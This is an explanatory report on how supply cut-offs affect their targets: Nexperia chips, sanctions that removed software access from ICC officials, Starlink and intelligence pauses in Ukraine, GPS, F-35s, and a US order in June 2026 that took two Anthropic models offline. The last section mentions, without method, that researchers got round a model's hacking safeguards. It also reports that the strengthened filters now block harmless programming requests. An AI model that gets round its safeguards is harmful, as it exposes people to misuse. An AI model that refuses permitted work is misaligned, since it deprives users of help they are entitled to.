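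The next day, 30 September, the Dutch economy minister used the rarely invoked Goods Availability Act to take the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) cites serious governance failings and the risk that Europe would lose important technology. An Amsterdam court also suspended the chief executive and transferred all but one of the company's shares to a trustee. The government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) stresses that the court made its own assessment.

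China responded in early October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Autofile's *Industry faces chip disruption* (2025) reported on 23 October that important European suppliers expected shortages within a week. Chan and Chan's *A crisis at chipmaker Nexperia sent automakers scrambling* reported that Honda had to stop production at a Mexican factory that makes its HR-V. Reuters' *China Block on Nexperia Chip Shipments Hobble Global Carmakers* (2025) described other manufacturers searching for stocks of chips. No one has published a reliable count of how many cars went unbuilt across the industry.

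China relaxed the block in November, and the Dutch minister suspended his order. Shortages continued because Nexperia's Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to the Dongguan plant in a fight over control. This was a company's decision rather than a government cut-off, but it left Nexperia's European and Chinese halves unable to work as before.

The dispute is unresolved. The court's measures were still in force in August 2026, according to *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (Global Times, 2026). Wingtech's revenue in the first half of the year was 94 per cent lower than a year earlier, but this is a poor measure of lost production because a parent company generally can't count the sales of a subsidiary it no longer controls. *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Wingtech was claiming 8 billion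 yuan from Nexperia and others. In November Nexperia was seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, accusing them of setting up a rival supply chain in China, according to *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026).

The Chinese side has been finding its own wafers. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) reports that it began looking for alternatives in late 2025 and has since resumed operations at Dongguan. An executive quoted by the state-run China Daily said it reached mass production on larger, 12-inch wafers in less than 11 months. These accounts come from one party to the dispute and do not show how much of the old output it has replaced.

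### How a cheap input stops an expensive factory

In 2018, South Korea bought only about $70 million of hydrogen fluoride from Japan and exported more than $120 billion of chips. The low cost gave chipmakers little to gain from finding a second supplier. But they still needed the chemical to clean wafers, and no amount of extra labour or silicon could replace it, so *s* in the substitution formula is close to zero.

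A price increase alone seldom stops production when the input is normally a small part of the product's cost. A carmaker that earns $2,000 on each car would still make money if the price of a 50-cent chip rose to $1,000. For the same reason, most users of rare earths could keep buying small amounts in 2011 even after prices had multiplied. Honda had to contend with a shortage because no approved chips were available when it needed them, and a carmaker has to test a different chip before using it in a brake or an airbag.

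Approval is also slow in chipmaking. TES, a Korean equipment maker, says that even the height of a customer's ceiling could affect how its machines worked, and that it sometimes had to redevelop them (Moon, 2026, *Korea makes world-class memory chips. Can its suppliers catch up?*). Developing a machine and getting it approved can take five to six years. The head of a new Korean test facility estimates that domestic companies supply only about 30 per cent of the materials, parts and equipment that South Korea's chip industry uses.

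Diversifying becomes harder to justify once supplies return. A Korean trade professor quoted by Asia Economy estimated that companies had been paying 110 or 120 won for imports that would have cost 100 won from Japan. A company pays that premium every year but benefits only if supplies are cut off again, and a rival that goes back to the cheapest supplier can undercut it. New producers can also be undercut, as the owners of Mountain Pass discovered when rare-earth prices fell. China still refined more than 91 per cent of the world's rare earths in 2024, and in April 2025 it again restricted exports of several of them.

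## What happens when an organisation loses its software or e-mail?

An organisation cannot stockpile e-mail, or any other service that runs on a supplier's computers, the way a carmaker can stockpile a few weeks' worth of chips. Since 2019, sanctions have interrupted or threatened American software services for designers in Venezuela, programmers in Iran, an Indian oil refiner and the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC).

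### The prosecutor's mailbox

The ICC in The Hague tries individuals for war crimes and crimes against humanity. In November 2024 its judges issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order imposing sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor who had requested the warrant, which barred American companies from providing him with services. *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) reported in May that, according to court staff, Microsoft had cancelled Khan's e-mail address and he had moved to the Swiss service Proton Mail. He had also lost the use of his British bank accounts.

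Microsoft soon confirmed to a Dutch website that a sanctioned official no longer had access to its services, according to Techzine's *Dutch parliament highly critical of Microsoft's ICC blockade*. But Microsoft (2025) wrote in an e-mail to a Dutch senator on 26 May that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Its president, Brad Smith, told journalists the same, according to Heise's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. These denials concerned the court as a customer, and Khan was only one of its users.

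In February 2026 a Microsoft vice-president, Hugh Milward, went further, telling the British Parliament's Business and Trade Committee that disconnecting Khan was "the ICC's decision", not Microsoft's (*Oral evidence*, 2026). He compared the court to Parliament, whose digital service decides who may use its e-mail. Chavez writes that Microsoft later corrected this testimony as inaccurate, after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose all service. The company also apologised to the committee, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

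It is still unclear who disabled the account. If the reports of a warning are right, this hardly matters, because the court had to give up one mailbox to keep the rest. Microsoft could then truthfully say that it had never suspended service to the court.

In its e-mail to the senator, Microsoft wrote that the sanctions had earlier been much broader in scope, and that the Dutch government had helped to narrow them. Microsoft had held similar talks in Washington, and it said the narrower scope was the reason the court still had service. The company had an obvious interest in presenting itself as the court's defender, but the e-mail suggests that the court came close to losing much more than one account.

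### A judge without a credit card

In August 2025 the United States added Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, to its sanctions list. *America's tech kill-switch* (Tamma and Moens, 2026) reports that he lost everyday services within days. He could no longer have an American credit card, and bank transfers bounced. Booking.com and Expedia cancelled his hotel reservations, and UPS returned parcels. He couldn't rent a bicycle from the Paris public scheme, which requires a card as a guarantee. His health insurer tried to drop him.

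Guillou calls this a "civil death", according to IO+'s *How a French judge exposes your tech dependency* (2026). The Guardian's *Credit cards cancelled, Google accounts closed* (2026) describes how two other judges, Kimberly Prost and Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza, have lived under the same sanctions. Guillou could still pay with cash and with iDEAL, a Dutch payment system, so his losses were smallest where a national alternative existed.

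### What happened to the court's work?

*How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* (2026), an article on the news site Justice Info, gives a milder account than Quell's headline, which said the sanctions had halted the court's work. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading who studies the court's use of technology, told the site that the prosecutor's office slowed in the first few months while staff worked out what they could do without breaking the sanctions. Investigations continued. Some staff reportedly lost access to entire case files, and the court made backup copies of evidence in case Microsoft withdrew.

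Some of the contractors and non-governmental organisations that the court relies heavily on also reduced or stopped their work for it. The leaders of one organisation would not even answer e-mails from court officials, according to a passage from Quell's report reproduced in Belshaw's *The International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor has lost access to his email*.

The loss of Khan's mailbox caused little of this disruption, because he could write from a new address. The fear of prosecution affected Americans throughout the court and many of its partners. Khan also stepped aside in May 2025 during an investigation into alleged sexual misconduct, which he denies, and his absence would have disrupted the office anyway. Nobody has published a count of delayed investigations that could help separate these causes.

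### Moving away from American software

The court depends on American companies for more than e-mail. In 2022 it signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract for RelativityOne, a Chicago company's cloud program for reviewing and analysing evidence. Since 2023 the prosecutor's office has also stored evidence in eVault, from a Boston company.

On 31 October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source package developed by ZenDiS, a German public company. Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions* calls the move pre-emptive, because Washington was thought to be considering sanctions on the whole court. OpenDesk handles documents, e-mail and meetings, so it doesn't replace the evidence systems. Early in 2026 the court was still working with Microsoft, and Thorne could not tell how far the switch had progressed. In September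 the Russian trade publication CNews (2026) reported in *Больше никакой Америки* that the court had decided to give up every information system owned by a company under American jurisdiction.

European suppliers may withdraw too. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026) reports that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure e-mail, dropped its contracts with the International Criminal Court because it feared American sanctions. The same month, Azernews' *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (2026) reported that Microsoft had stopped working with the court, but its only source was a defence lawyer quoted by the Russian news agency TASS.

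### Sanctions on the whole court

The United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court itself on 9 October 2026. *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (Lee, 2026) reported that American companies had six months to wind down their business with the court. *'Piece by piece'* (Quell, 2026) listed technology companies among the suppliers it would lose.

Software got an exemption, however. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that the Treasury issued four licences with the sanctions, including one for information technology services. This licence has no end date and lets American companies supply, develop and maintain the court's business software, according to *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a summary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik of a report in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant. Another licence, for activities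 needed to keep the court running, lasts 180 days and so expires in early April 2027.

Thorne had expected sanctions on the whole court to "bring things to a halt". Because of the exemption, the court hasn't had to find out what happens if it loses all its American software at once. The exemption may have been partly commercial, since an anonymous source had told Justice Info that some governments were warning Washington that such sanctions would also hurt American companies. The Treasury can still withdraw the licence, and a nervous supplier can stop serving the court even while the licence is in force.

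### Europe cuts off an Indian refiner

On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent. The sanctions led Microsoft to suspend Nayara's Outlook e-mail, Teams and other office services within days, according to *When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025).

Christakis found no public evidence that the EU had ordered the suspension. The sanctions froze Nayara's assets within the EU and barred people and companies there from making "economic resources" available to it. Under the European Commission's guidance, services can count as economic resources. Microsoft is American, but EU law binds its European subsidiaries and staff. If they helped run Nayara's accounts, Microsoft's safest course was to suspend everything and look for a lawful arrangement afterwards.

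Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that Microsoft had given no notice and arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. India's government said that it did not recognise unilateral sanctions. Microsoft restored the services just before a scheduled hearing and said it was discussing "service continuity" with the EU. The lawsuit may have hastened the restoration, but the court had not yet ruled on Nayara's claims.

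The suspension disrupted Nayara's daily office work. The company also reportedly refined less oil, but shippers and insurers had started avoiding it because of the same sanctions, and that is a much more likely cause than the loss of e-mail.

### Adobe in Venezuela and GitHub in Iran

In October 2019 Adobe, the American maker of Photoshop, announced that it would close accounts throughout Venezuela, citing an August executive order aimed at the Venezuelan government. Most of Adobe's customers there had nothing to do with the government, but designers and photographers faced losing programs they had paid for and files stored with the company. According to Christakis, Adobe obtained a licence and restored service within weeks, after talks with American officials.

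In July 2019 GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers store code and work on it together, restricted users in Iran, Syria and Crimea. Users in Iran lost paid services and private projects, where companies and freelancers keep unfinished or confidential work. They could still use public projects, where anyone can read the code, so *'Kill Switch Shield' and the Recurring Erosion of Trust in US Tech* (Ortiz Freuler, 2025) overstates this by describing it as cutting off their access. In January 2021 GitHub announced that it had obtained an American licence to restore full service in Iran, but the licence did not cover Crimea.

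### Why companies cut off more than they must

Lawyers call it over-compliance when a company refuses business that sanctions would allow. Refusing can make financial sense. Breaking the sanctions on the court's officials can bring a fine of $1 million or 20 years in prison. Suppose a supplier earns $240 a year from a mailbox and sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that keeping it open will lead to the full fine. The expected fine is $1,000, about four times the annual revenue, before counting legal fees or the risk of prison.

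Vague law makes the risk seem greater. Zoé Paris, who works for a coalition of organisations that support the court, told Justice Info that her colleagues ask every day what "material support" and "providing services" mean. Guillou says that compliance departments now "prefer not to take any form of risk".

| Case | Target of the sanctions | What users lost or stood to lose | Service restored |
|---|---|---|---|
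| Adobe, 2019 | Venezuelan government | All accounts in the country | Within weeks, under a licence |
| GitHub, 2019 | Iran, through a broad embargo | Private projects and paid services | After about 18 months, under a licence |
| Karim Khan, 2025 | One person | His court e-mail | No restoration reported |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | One company | Microsoft e-mail and office services | Within days |

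Companies varied in how far they went beyond what sanctions required. Adobe's plan went well beyond an order that targeted a government. ProcoliX also did more than required when it dropped the court in September 2026, because the United States had by then sanctioned only individual officials. Khan's mailbox is a poor example of over-compliance because the executive order forbade American companies to serve him. GitHub also had to obey an embargo, and it left its public service open.

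Governments have tried to reassure suppliers. In December 2025, Dutch ministers said they were talking to the court's service providers to prevent them from going further than sanctions require. Guillou wants the EU to use its Blocking Statute, a 1990s law that can forbid European companies to comply with specified foreign sanctions. IO+ doubts that many companies would obey it if they risked losing access to the American market.

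Restoring a hosted service is technically easy, since nobody has to ship or rebuild anything. How long it takes depends more on whether the government that imposed the sanctions objects. American officials had little reason to keep Photoshop from Venezuelan designers, and the EU wanted to reduce Russian oil revenue, not stop an Indian company's e-mail. Khan was the intended target of the US sanctions against him, so Washington had no similar reason to make an exception.

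### Who leaves, and what they fear

The court is the best-documented case of an organisation changing its software after a scare. The BBC's *Should Europe wean itself off US tech?* reports that the German state of Schleswig-Holstein is also replacing Microsoft's products with open-source ones, and that Denmark's digital ministry is testing a similar change. The state government approved the German project in 2024, before Khan lost his mailbox, so that loss can't have prompted it. Saving money and avoiding dependence on one supplier were already good reasons to switch. It is also unknown how many Venezuelan designers or Iranian programmers left Adobe and GitHub for good.

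European politicians worry about a much larger cut-off, in which the American government orders cloud services shut down across the continent. Three American companies provide about 70 per cent of Europe's cloud infrastructure. Robin Berjon, who advises EU policymakers, told the BBC that such an order would throw hospital computer systems into chaos. Matthias Bauer, who directs a trade-policy think-tank in Brussels, thought an order like that realistic only if Europe and the United States were close to war. Washington has never given one, but the fear of it has helped to shape the EU's proposed sovereignty law. Christakis notes that suspensions of core digital services have been rare and narrow.

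The worst recorded outcome is the collapse of Amsterdam Trade Bank in April 2022. The United States and Britain had imposed sanctions on its Russian parent, Alfa Bank, and many of Amsterdam Trade Bank's digital suppliers said they could no longer support it. The bank went bankrupt although its assets still exceeded its debts. Deutsche Bank, ING and UBS had also blocked its accounts, so it might well have failed even if its software had kept working.

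## What have cut-offs done to armed forces in wartime?

An army that loses a digital service during a battle has much less time to replace it than a court or a refinery would. Ukraine lost access to American intelligence for about a week in March 2025. Both Ukrainian and Russian forces have lost access to Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Most of the evidence comes from soldiers and officials who take a side in the war, so it is weaker than the customs records and company accounts that economists use to study trade restrictions.

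### A week without American intelligence

On 28 February 2025 President Trump and President Zelensky quarrelled in the Oval Office, where they had planned to sign a deal on Ukraine's minerals. The United States then paused arms deliveries and, on 5 March, intelligence sharing. It announced the end of both pauses on 11 March. Some intelligence may have stopped before 5 March. A Ukrainian officer in Russia's Kursk region said that 3 March was the last time he received American coordinates for a long-range drone strike, according to the Daily Herald.

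The best-documented loss was satellite imagery. *Ukrainian forces lose access to Maxar satellite imagery via the US* (Haworth, Pshemyskiy and colleagues, 2025) reported that a US intelligence agency had suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images that the US government buys. Many came from Maxar, which can photograph important places every three to four hours, according to The Kyiv Independent's *What Trump's intelligence sharing pause cost Ukraine*. Ukraine could still use images it had bought itself.

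Accounts differ on what else stopped. American defence officials told CNN that they had scaled back intelligence for attacks but still shared what Ukraine needed to defend itself. But a Ukrainian government source told Time that Ukraine could no longer detect approaching Russian aircraft. Harward, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, March 8, 2025*, relayed both accounts for the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington research group, but could not verify the effects on the battlefield. American sources told the New York Times that the pause had affected strike warnings, according to Meduza's *U.S. pause on intelligence sharing with Ukraine* (2025). Starlink stayed on throughout, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian military operations hampered as US cuts critical intelligence sharing*.

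European governments could make up only part of the loss. The United States has nearly 250 military satellites, while its NATO allies have about 50 between them. The allies could pass on some American intelligence, but they worried that doing so would damage their relations with Washington. Even so, none of the people quoted in The Kyiv Independent's article thought the pause was an irreversible catastrophe, because Ukraine still had its own drones and radio intercepts.

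At talks in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, on 11 March, Ukraine said it would accept an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire if Russia did the same (Scoop, *Joint Statement On The United States-Ukraine Meeting In Jeddah*, 2025). The two governments also agreed to conclude the minerals deal as soon as possible. Zelensky had already offered a narrower truce in the air and at sea on 4 March, before the intelligence pause was announced, so the pause can explain only part of what he conceded. The Polish research institute OSW called the outcome a *Tactical success for Kyiv* (2025). Russia rejected the 30-day ceasefire, so Ukraine never had to carry out its side.

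### Did the pause cost Ukraine its foothold in Kursk?

Ukrainian troops entered Kursk in August 2024 and held about 1,330 square kilometres at their peak. Russia retook about 285 square kilometres between the Oval Office quarrel and the Jeddah talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Did the US intel and military support pause lead to Russia's Kursk advance?* Russian attacks there intensified on 6 and 7 March, right after the suspension. Ukrainian soldiers told the New York Times that the lack of American intelligence was "especially problematic" in Kursk (Meduza, 2025).

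The pause could have helped Russia by making Ukraine's long-range weapons less accurate. Ukraine's US-made HIMARS rocket launchers depend heavily on American coordinates, and troops who lost access to those coordinates had to find targets with their own drones. Harward and her co-authors saw no reports of HIMARS strikes supporting the Kursk operation on 7 or 8 March. One of them, George Barros, told the Washington Examiner that Russian forces could also gather for a counterattack without being seen. He was "pretty confident" that the pause hastened Ukraine's decision to withdraw, but said Ukraine might have lost the territory anyway.

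The Insider's *The Kursk gambit* argues that the pause hampered precision strikes but did not trigger the withdrawal. Ukraine's supply roads had already been under growing attack since late December, and North Korean troops had added to Russia's advantage in numbers. Russia was also using many drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, which made them immune to radio jamming. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that Russian troops were within five kilometres of the main supply road by 12 March.

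Events elsewhere on the front also suggest that the pause was not the main cause of the Kursk collapse. A soldier near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, said his satellite service had "simply disappeared". Yet *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, March 9, 2025* (Evans, Wolkov and colleagues, 2025) recorded small Ukrainian advances there in the same days. The comparison is rough, because Russia was concentrating its attacks on Kursk. Evans and colleagues call the timing of the collapse "noteworthy" and any direct link to the pause "unclear". The pause probably sped up a withdrawal that Ukraine would soon have had to make anyway.

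### SpaceX's limits on Ukraine

Ukraine's army has used Starlink since the first days of the 2022 invasion to coordinate units, send drone video and direct artillery. In September 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to activate the service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet with explosive sea drones. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage there, but later corrected himself because the area had no coverage at the time. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He also cited US sanctions on Crimea and said he would have activated the service if the US president had ordered it.

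Reuters reported in July 2025 that Elon Musk had ordered a shutdown of Starlink in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, in areas including part of the Kherson region. According to Reuters, Ukrainian troops lost contact with one another and failed in an attempt to encircle a Russian position. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Ukraine recaptured the city of Kherson in November 2022, so the shutdown, if it happened, at most delayed the counter-offensive. In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones.

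A company made these decisions, and Chavez notes that it needed no American order to do so. Ukraine could at least ask Washington to intervene, but that would not help if Washington wanted the service cut.

In February 2025, Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's Starlink access after Zelensky turned down an early version of the minerals deal. Musk said the report was false. In March he wrote that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse" if he turned Starlink off, but then wrote that he would never do so. Ukraine signed a revised minerals deal on 30 April. By then the United States had also paused arms deliveries and intelligence sharing, so nobody can tell how much the reported Starlink threat influenced the decision to sign.

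### Threats over refineries in October 2026

Washington used intelligence as leverage again in November 2025, when it threatened to cut off intelligence and weapons unless Ukraine accepted the framework of a 28-point peace plan, according to sources quoted by the Cyprus Mail (2025). Ukraine negotiated changes to the plan instead of signing it by the American deadline.

On 11 October 2026 Trump announced that Russia and Ukraine would stop attacking each other's energy facilities. *US threatens to cut intel sharing with Ukraine* (Rushton, 2026) reports that American officials then threatened to end intelligence sharing, and European purchases of American arms for Ukraine, if Ukraine kept striking Russian refineries. Soon afterwards, five Russian ballistic missiles hit Kyiv without early warning from Ukraine's partners. Trump denied that the United States had stopped sharing intelligence. A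 Ukrainian official said Kyiv was told of a "failure", which suggested a cause such as the weather, according to *Ukraine had no intelligence from partners about missiles headed to Kyiv* (PBS News, 2026).

On 14 October SpaceX restricted the Ukrainian military's Starlink terminals without warning, which disrupted several front-line missions, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine to resume refinery strikes after U.S. cuts intelligence sharing, Starlink* (2026). Some reports attributed this to technical problems, but Zelensky blamed a lack of "political will". Musk said that the US government decides the limits on Ukraine's use of Starlink. If he is right, this was a government cut-off that a company carried out, unlike the 2022 limits.

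Ukraine stopped its refinery strikes for three days, but Russia kept attacking Ukrainian energy facilities, and on 15 October Zelensky said Ukraine would resume its strikes. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv* that, according to Ukrainian officials, some key American intelligence appeared to have stopped. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, denied any pause. Ukraine was meanwhile discussing European alternatives to Starlink and to American air defences, according to Euronews' *Rubio denies there was any pause in US intel sharing with Ukraine* (2026).

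### Russia loses its smuggled terminals

Russian forces had also come to rely on Starlink, although SpaceX blocks the service inside Russia. They imported terminals through third countries and activated them under other people's names, according to The Insider. Some long-range drones may also have carried terminals. At Ukraine's request, SpaceX first blocked terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour. In early February 2026 it disconnected every terminal in Ukraine not on a list approved by the Ukrainian defence ministry.

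Russian units lost communications at once when their Starlink terminals were blocked. *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline* (Naber, 2026) quotes a soldier from a conversation that a Ukrainian unit intercepted and shared: "All we've got left now are radios, cables and pigeons." The unit could choose which conversations to share, so it may have picked the most dramatic. In *'Don't believe in fairy tales'* (Post, 2026), a Ukrainian commander said that Russian drone pilots now had to pass on information by radio, where he could listen in. *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) cites a source in Ukraine's General Staff who reported fewer attacks in some areas.

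Euromaidan Press (2026) links the outage to Ukraine's recapture of 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February. Accounts from outside observers give less reason to credit the outage with the whole gain. OSW (2026) reports that Russian troops used mainly traditional communications for several days, and cites a Ukrainian adviser's statement on 9 February that Russia had begun mass deliveries of its own satellite terminals. RBC-Ukraine's *How Starlink and Telegram outages hit Russian army* (2026) reports that the head of Estonian military intelligence said Russian coordination had slowed and attacks had become less intense, but attributed this partly to Russia's own restrictions on Telegram, a messaging app that many of its soldiers used.

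A BBC report carried by The Star (2026) said it was too early to judge the cut-off's impact. There is good evidence that the cut-off disrupted communications, but nobody has separated its effect on territory from the effects of the Telegram restrictions and Ukraine's decision to counterattack.

Most Ukrainian users had registered their terminals in time and had no serious problems. SpaceX could therefore cut off one army and keep serving the other in the same territory, which a supplier of spare parts or chips can rarely do.

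### Did the United States refuse India GPS in 1999?

Indian media often report that the United States refused India GPS data during the Kargil war of 1999, when Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. A typical account, in a Times of India article from April 2014, says that the Indian military sought GPS data for the region and the United States refused, but does not say who asked, who refused or when. No published document from either government is known to confirm the story.

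The story is also misleading about how GPS works. A receiver calculates its own position from signals that the satellites broadcast to everyone, so India had no need to request data for Kargil. Until 2000, however, the United States did degrade the civilian signal, mainly by varying its timing, a practice called Selective Availability. A radio signal travels 30 metres in 100 nanoseconds, so a timing error of that size makes a satellite seem 30 metres nearer or farther than it is. With such errors from several satellites, a civilian receiver was usually accurate to within about 100 metres, compared with 20 metres or better without them.

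The degradation affected civilian receivers everywhere, including any used by Pakistani troops, so Washington could not have aimed it at India alone. Users could remove most of the error by placing a second receiver at a precisely known position to measure the error and broadcast a correction. An error of 100 metres hardly matters to a patrol looking for the right valley, but it can make a bomb miss a bunker. According to Benjamin Lambeth's 2012 history of the air campaign, Indian pilots used GPS to help them bomb from high altitude, which is hard to reconcile with a general refusal.

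The United States also reserved a more accurate, encrypted signal for its own forces and approved allies. It may have refused India that signal, or maps or satellite pictures, and later accounts may have turned this into a refusal of GPS itself, but this is only a guess.

President Clinton ended Selective Availability in May 2000. He said the United States had shown it could deny GPS signals in a particular region when its security was threatened. Other governments therefore still had a reason to want their own systems.

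### NavIC and BeiDou

India approved a regional navigation system, now called NavIC, in 2006, seven years after the Kargil war and six years after Selective Availability ended. That delay is a reason to doubt the popular explanation, the Kargil story. A general wish for a signal that no foreign government controlled is enough to explain the decision. India was also working with the American company Raytheon on a system that makes GPS more accurate for aircraft, so it evidently did not expect to lose GPS soon.

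NavIC has not made India fully independent. Its early satellites carried Swiss-made atomic clocks, several of which failed, and by mid-2025 only about four satellites could provide full navigation services.

China's BeiDou satellite navigation system has a similar origin story, but the project predates the incident. A Chinese engineer proposed such a system in 1983, and the government approved BeiDou in 1994. In March 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan and reportedly lost track of two of them. The South China Morning Post reported in 2009 that the Chinese military suspected American interference with GPS and resolved to build its own system after this "unforgettable humiliation". The 1991 Gulf War, in which GPS gave American forces a clear advantage, fits BeiDou's dates better. The 1996 episode may have strengthened the case for extending BeiDou to the whole world, which China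 completed in 2020. As with Europe's Ariane rocket, fear of dependence seems to have helped a project that engineers already wanted to build.

### Can Washington switch off an F-35?

After the March 2025 pause, rumours spread in Europe that the United States could remotely disable the F-35, the American fighter that many European air forces fly. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* describes these fears but offers no evidence that such a switch exists. The American office that runs the F-35 programme denied that there is one, and Belgium's chief of defence said that the F-35 was "not a remote-controlled aircraft". The seller's denial doesn't prove that there is no switch, but a hidden one would also endanger America's own F-35s if an enemy found it.

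The US government could weaken a foreign F-35 fleet without a kill switch, by withholding updates to its data and software. Each aircraft carries mission data files, a library of radar and other signals that helps it identify threats. Laboratories in the United States prepare most of these files. An F-35 with an old file can still fly and fire its weapons, but it may not recognise a new or modified Russian radar. Without software updates, faults would remain and the aircraft could not use some new weapons.

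Losing the supply of spare parts would eventually ground aircraft. Foreign F-35 operators draw on a shared international pool of spares, and shortages are common even with full American support. The US Government Accountability Office found that in March 2023 only about 55 per cent of American F-35s could fly at least one of their assigned missions, partly because of repair delays and a lack of parts. An air force without access to the pool would have to take parts from some of its jets to keep the others flying, as Russian airlines have done with airliners.

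The closest precedent involves Ukraine's F-16s, an older American fighter. Evans and colleagues cite a March 2025 Forbes report that the United States had stopped supporting the jets' radar jammers. A jammer without updates still works, but it becomes less effective as Russia changes its radars. The pause was too short to show how quickly that happens.

Buying a European fighter would not necessarily remove the risk of an American cut-off. CSIS notes that Sweden's Gripen contains a lot of American-controlled technology, which Washington could refuse to license, and that French weapons contain the least. European companies also make parts for the F-35, which gives their governments some leverage over Washington, though much less than Washington has over them.

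## What followed when Washington withdrew two AI models in June 2026?

The United States can have an AI model switched off, though nobody has shown that it can do the same to a foreign F-35. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours Anthropic took both offline for all customers worldwide. According to Chavez, the government had never before used export controls to pull a working AI model off the market.

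Washington named no target state in the order and asked nothing of any foreign government, so the case can't show whether a cut-off changes a country's policy. It is better evidence about dependence, because users in allied countries lost the models overnight even though Washington had no dispute with those countries.

### From release to restoration

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share the same underlying system, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use such models to find and fix weaknesses in software. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of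 their report.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded with a private "is informed" letter, which reached Anthropic at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon. The letter required the company to have a licence to supply either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own foreign employees. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic would also have to apply for each licence individually.

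Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, Americans included. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company apologised to customers, called the order a misunderstanding and said its other models would stay available.

The company's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The London think-tank Chatham House pointed out in *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) that these partners were all American companies and agencies. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 30 June the department withdrew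 the whole order, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still arranging access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

Under the terms listed in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic's own list of commitments also includes giving officials early access to test new models and their safeguards, and providing a large amount of computing power for government research. The company strengthened Fable 5's filters, which now block a larger number of harmless programming requests too.

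Therefore, only an American company changed its behaviour to get the order lifted, and foreign governments that wanted the models back had nothing to concede.

### Is using a model an export?

An AI company's customers do not receive a copy of the model. They send questions to the company's servers, which return answers. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that would let anyone with enough computing power run it, stay on those servers.

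Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Freifeld that the department had never used that section. The second was a rule on items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for this worry. But the department had never used such grounds to demand a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

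One argument for the department is that the model's answers may themselves count as controlled technology. Export rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An answer that helps someone build a tool for cyberattacks might qualify, and it certainly reaches the user. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein set out this theory three days after the order, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), and called the government's authority plausible. But Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg had not yet published, restricted the models themselves, not particular answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone make.

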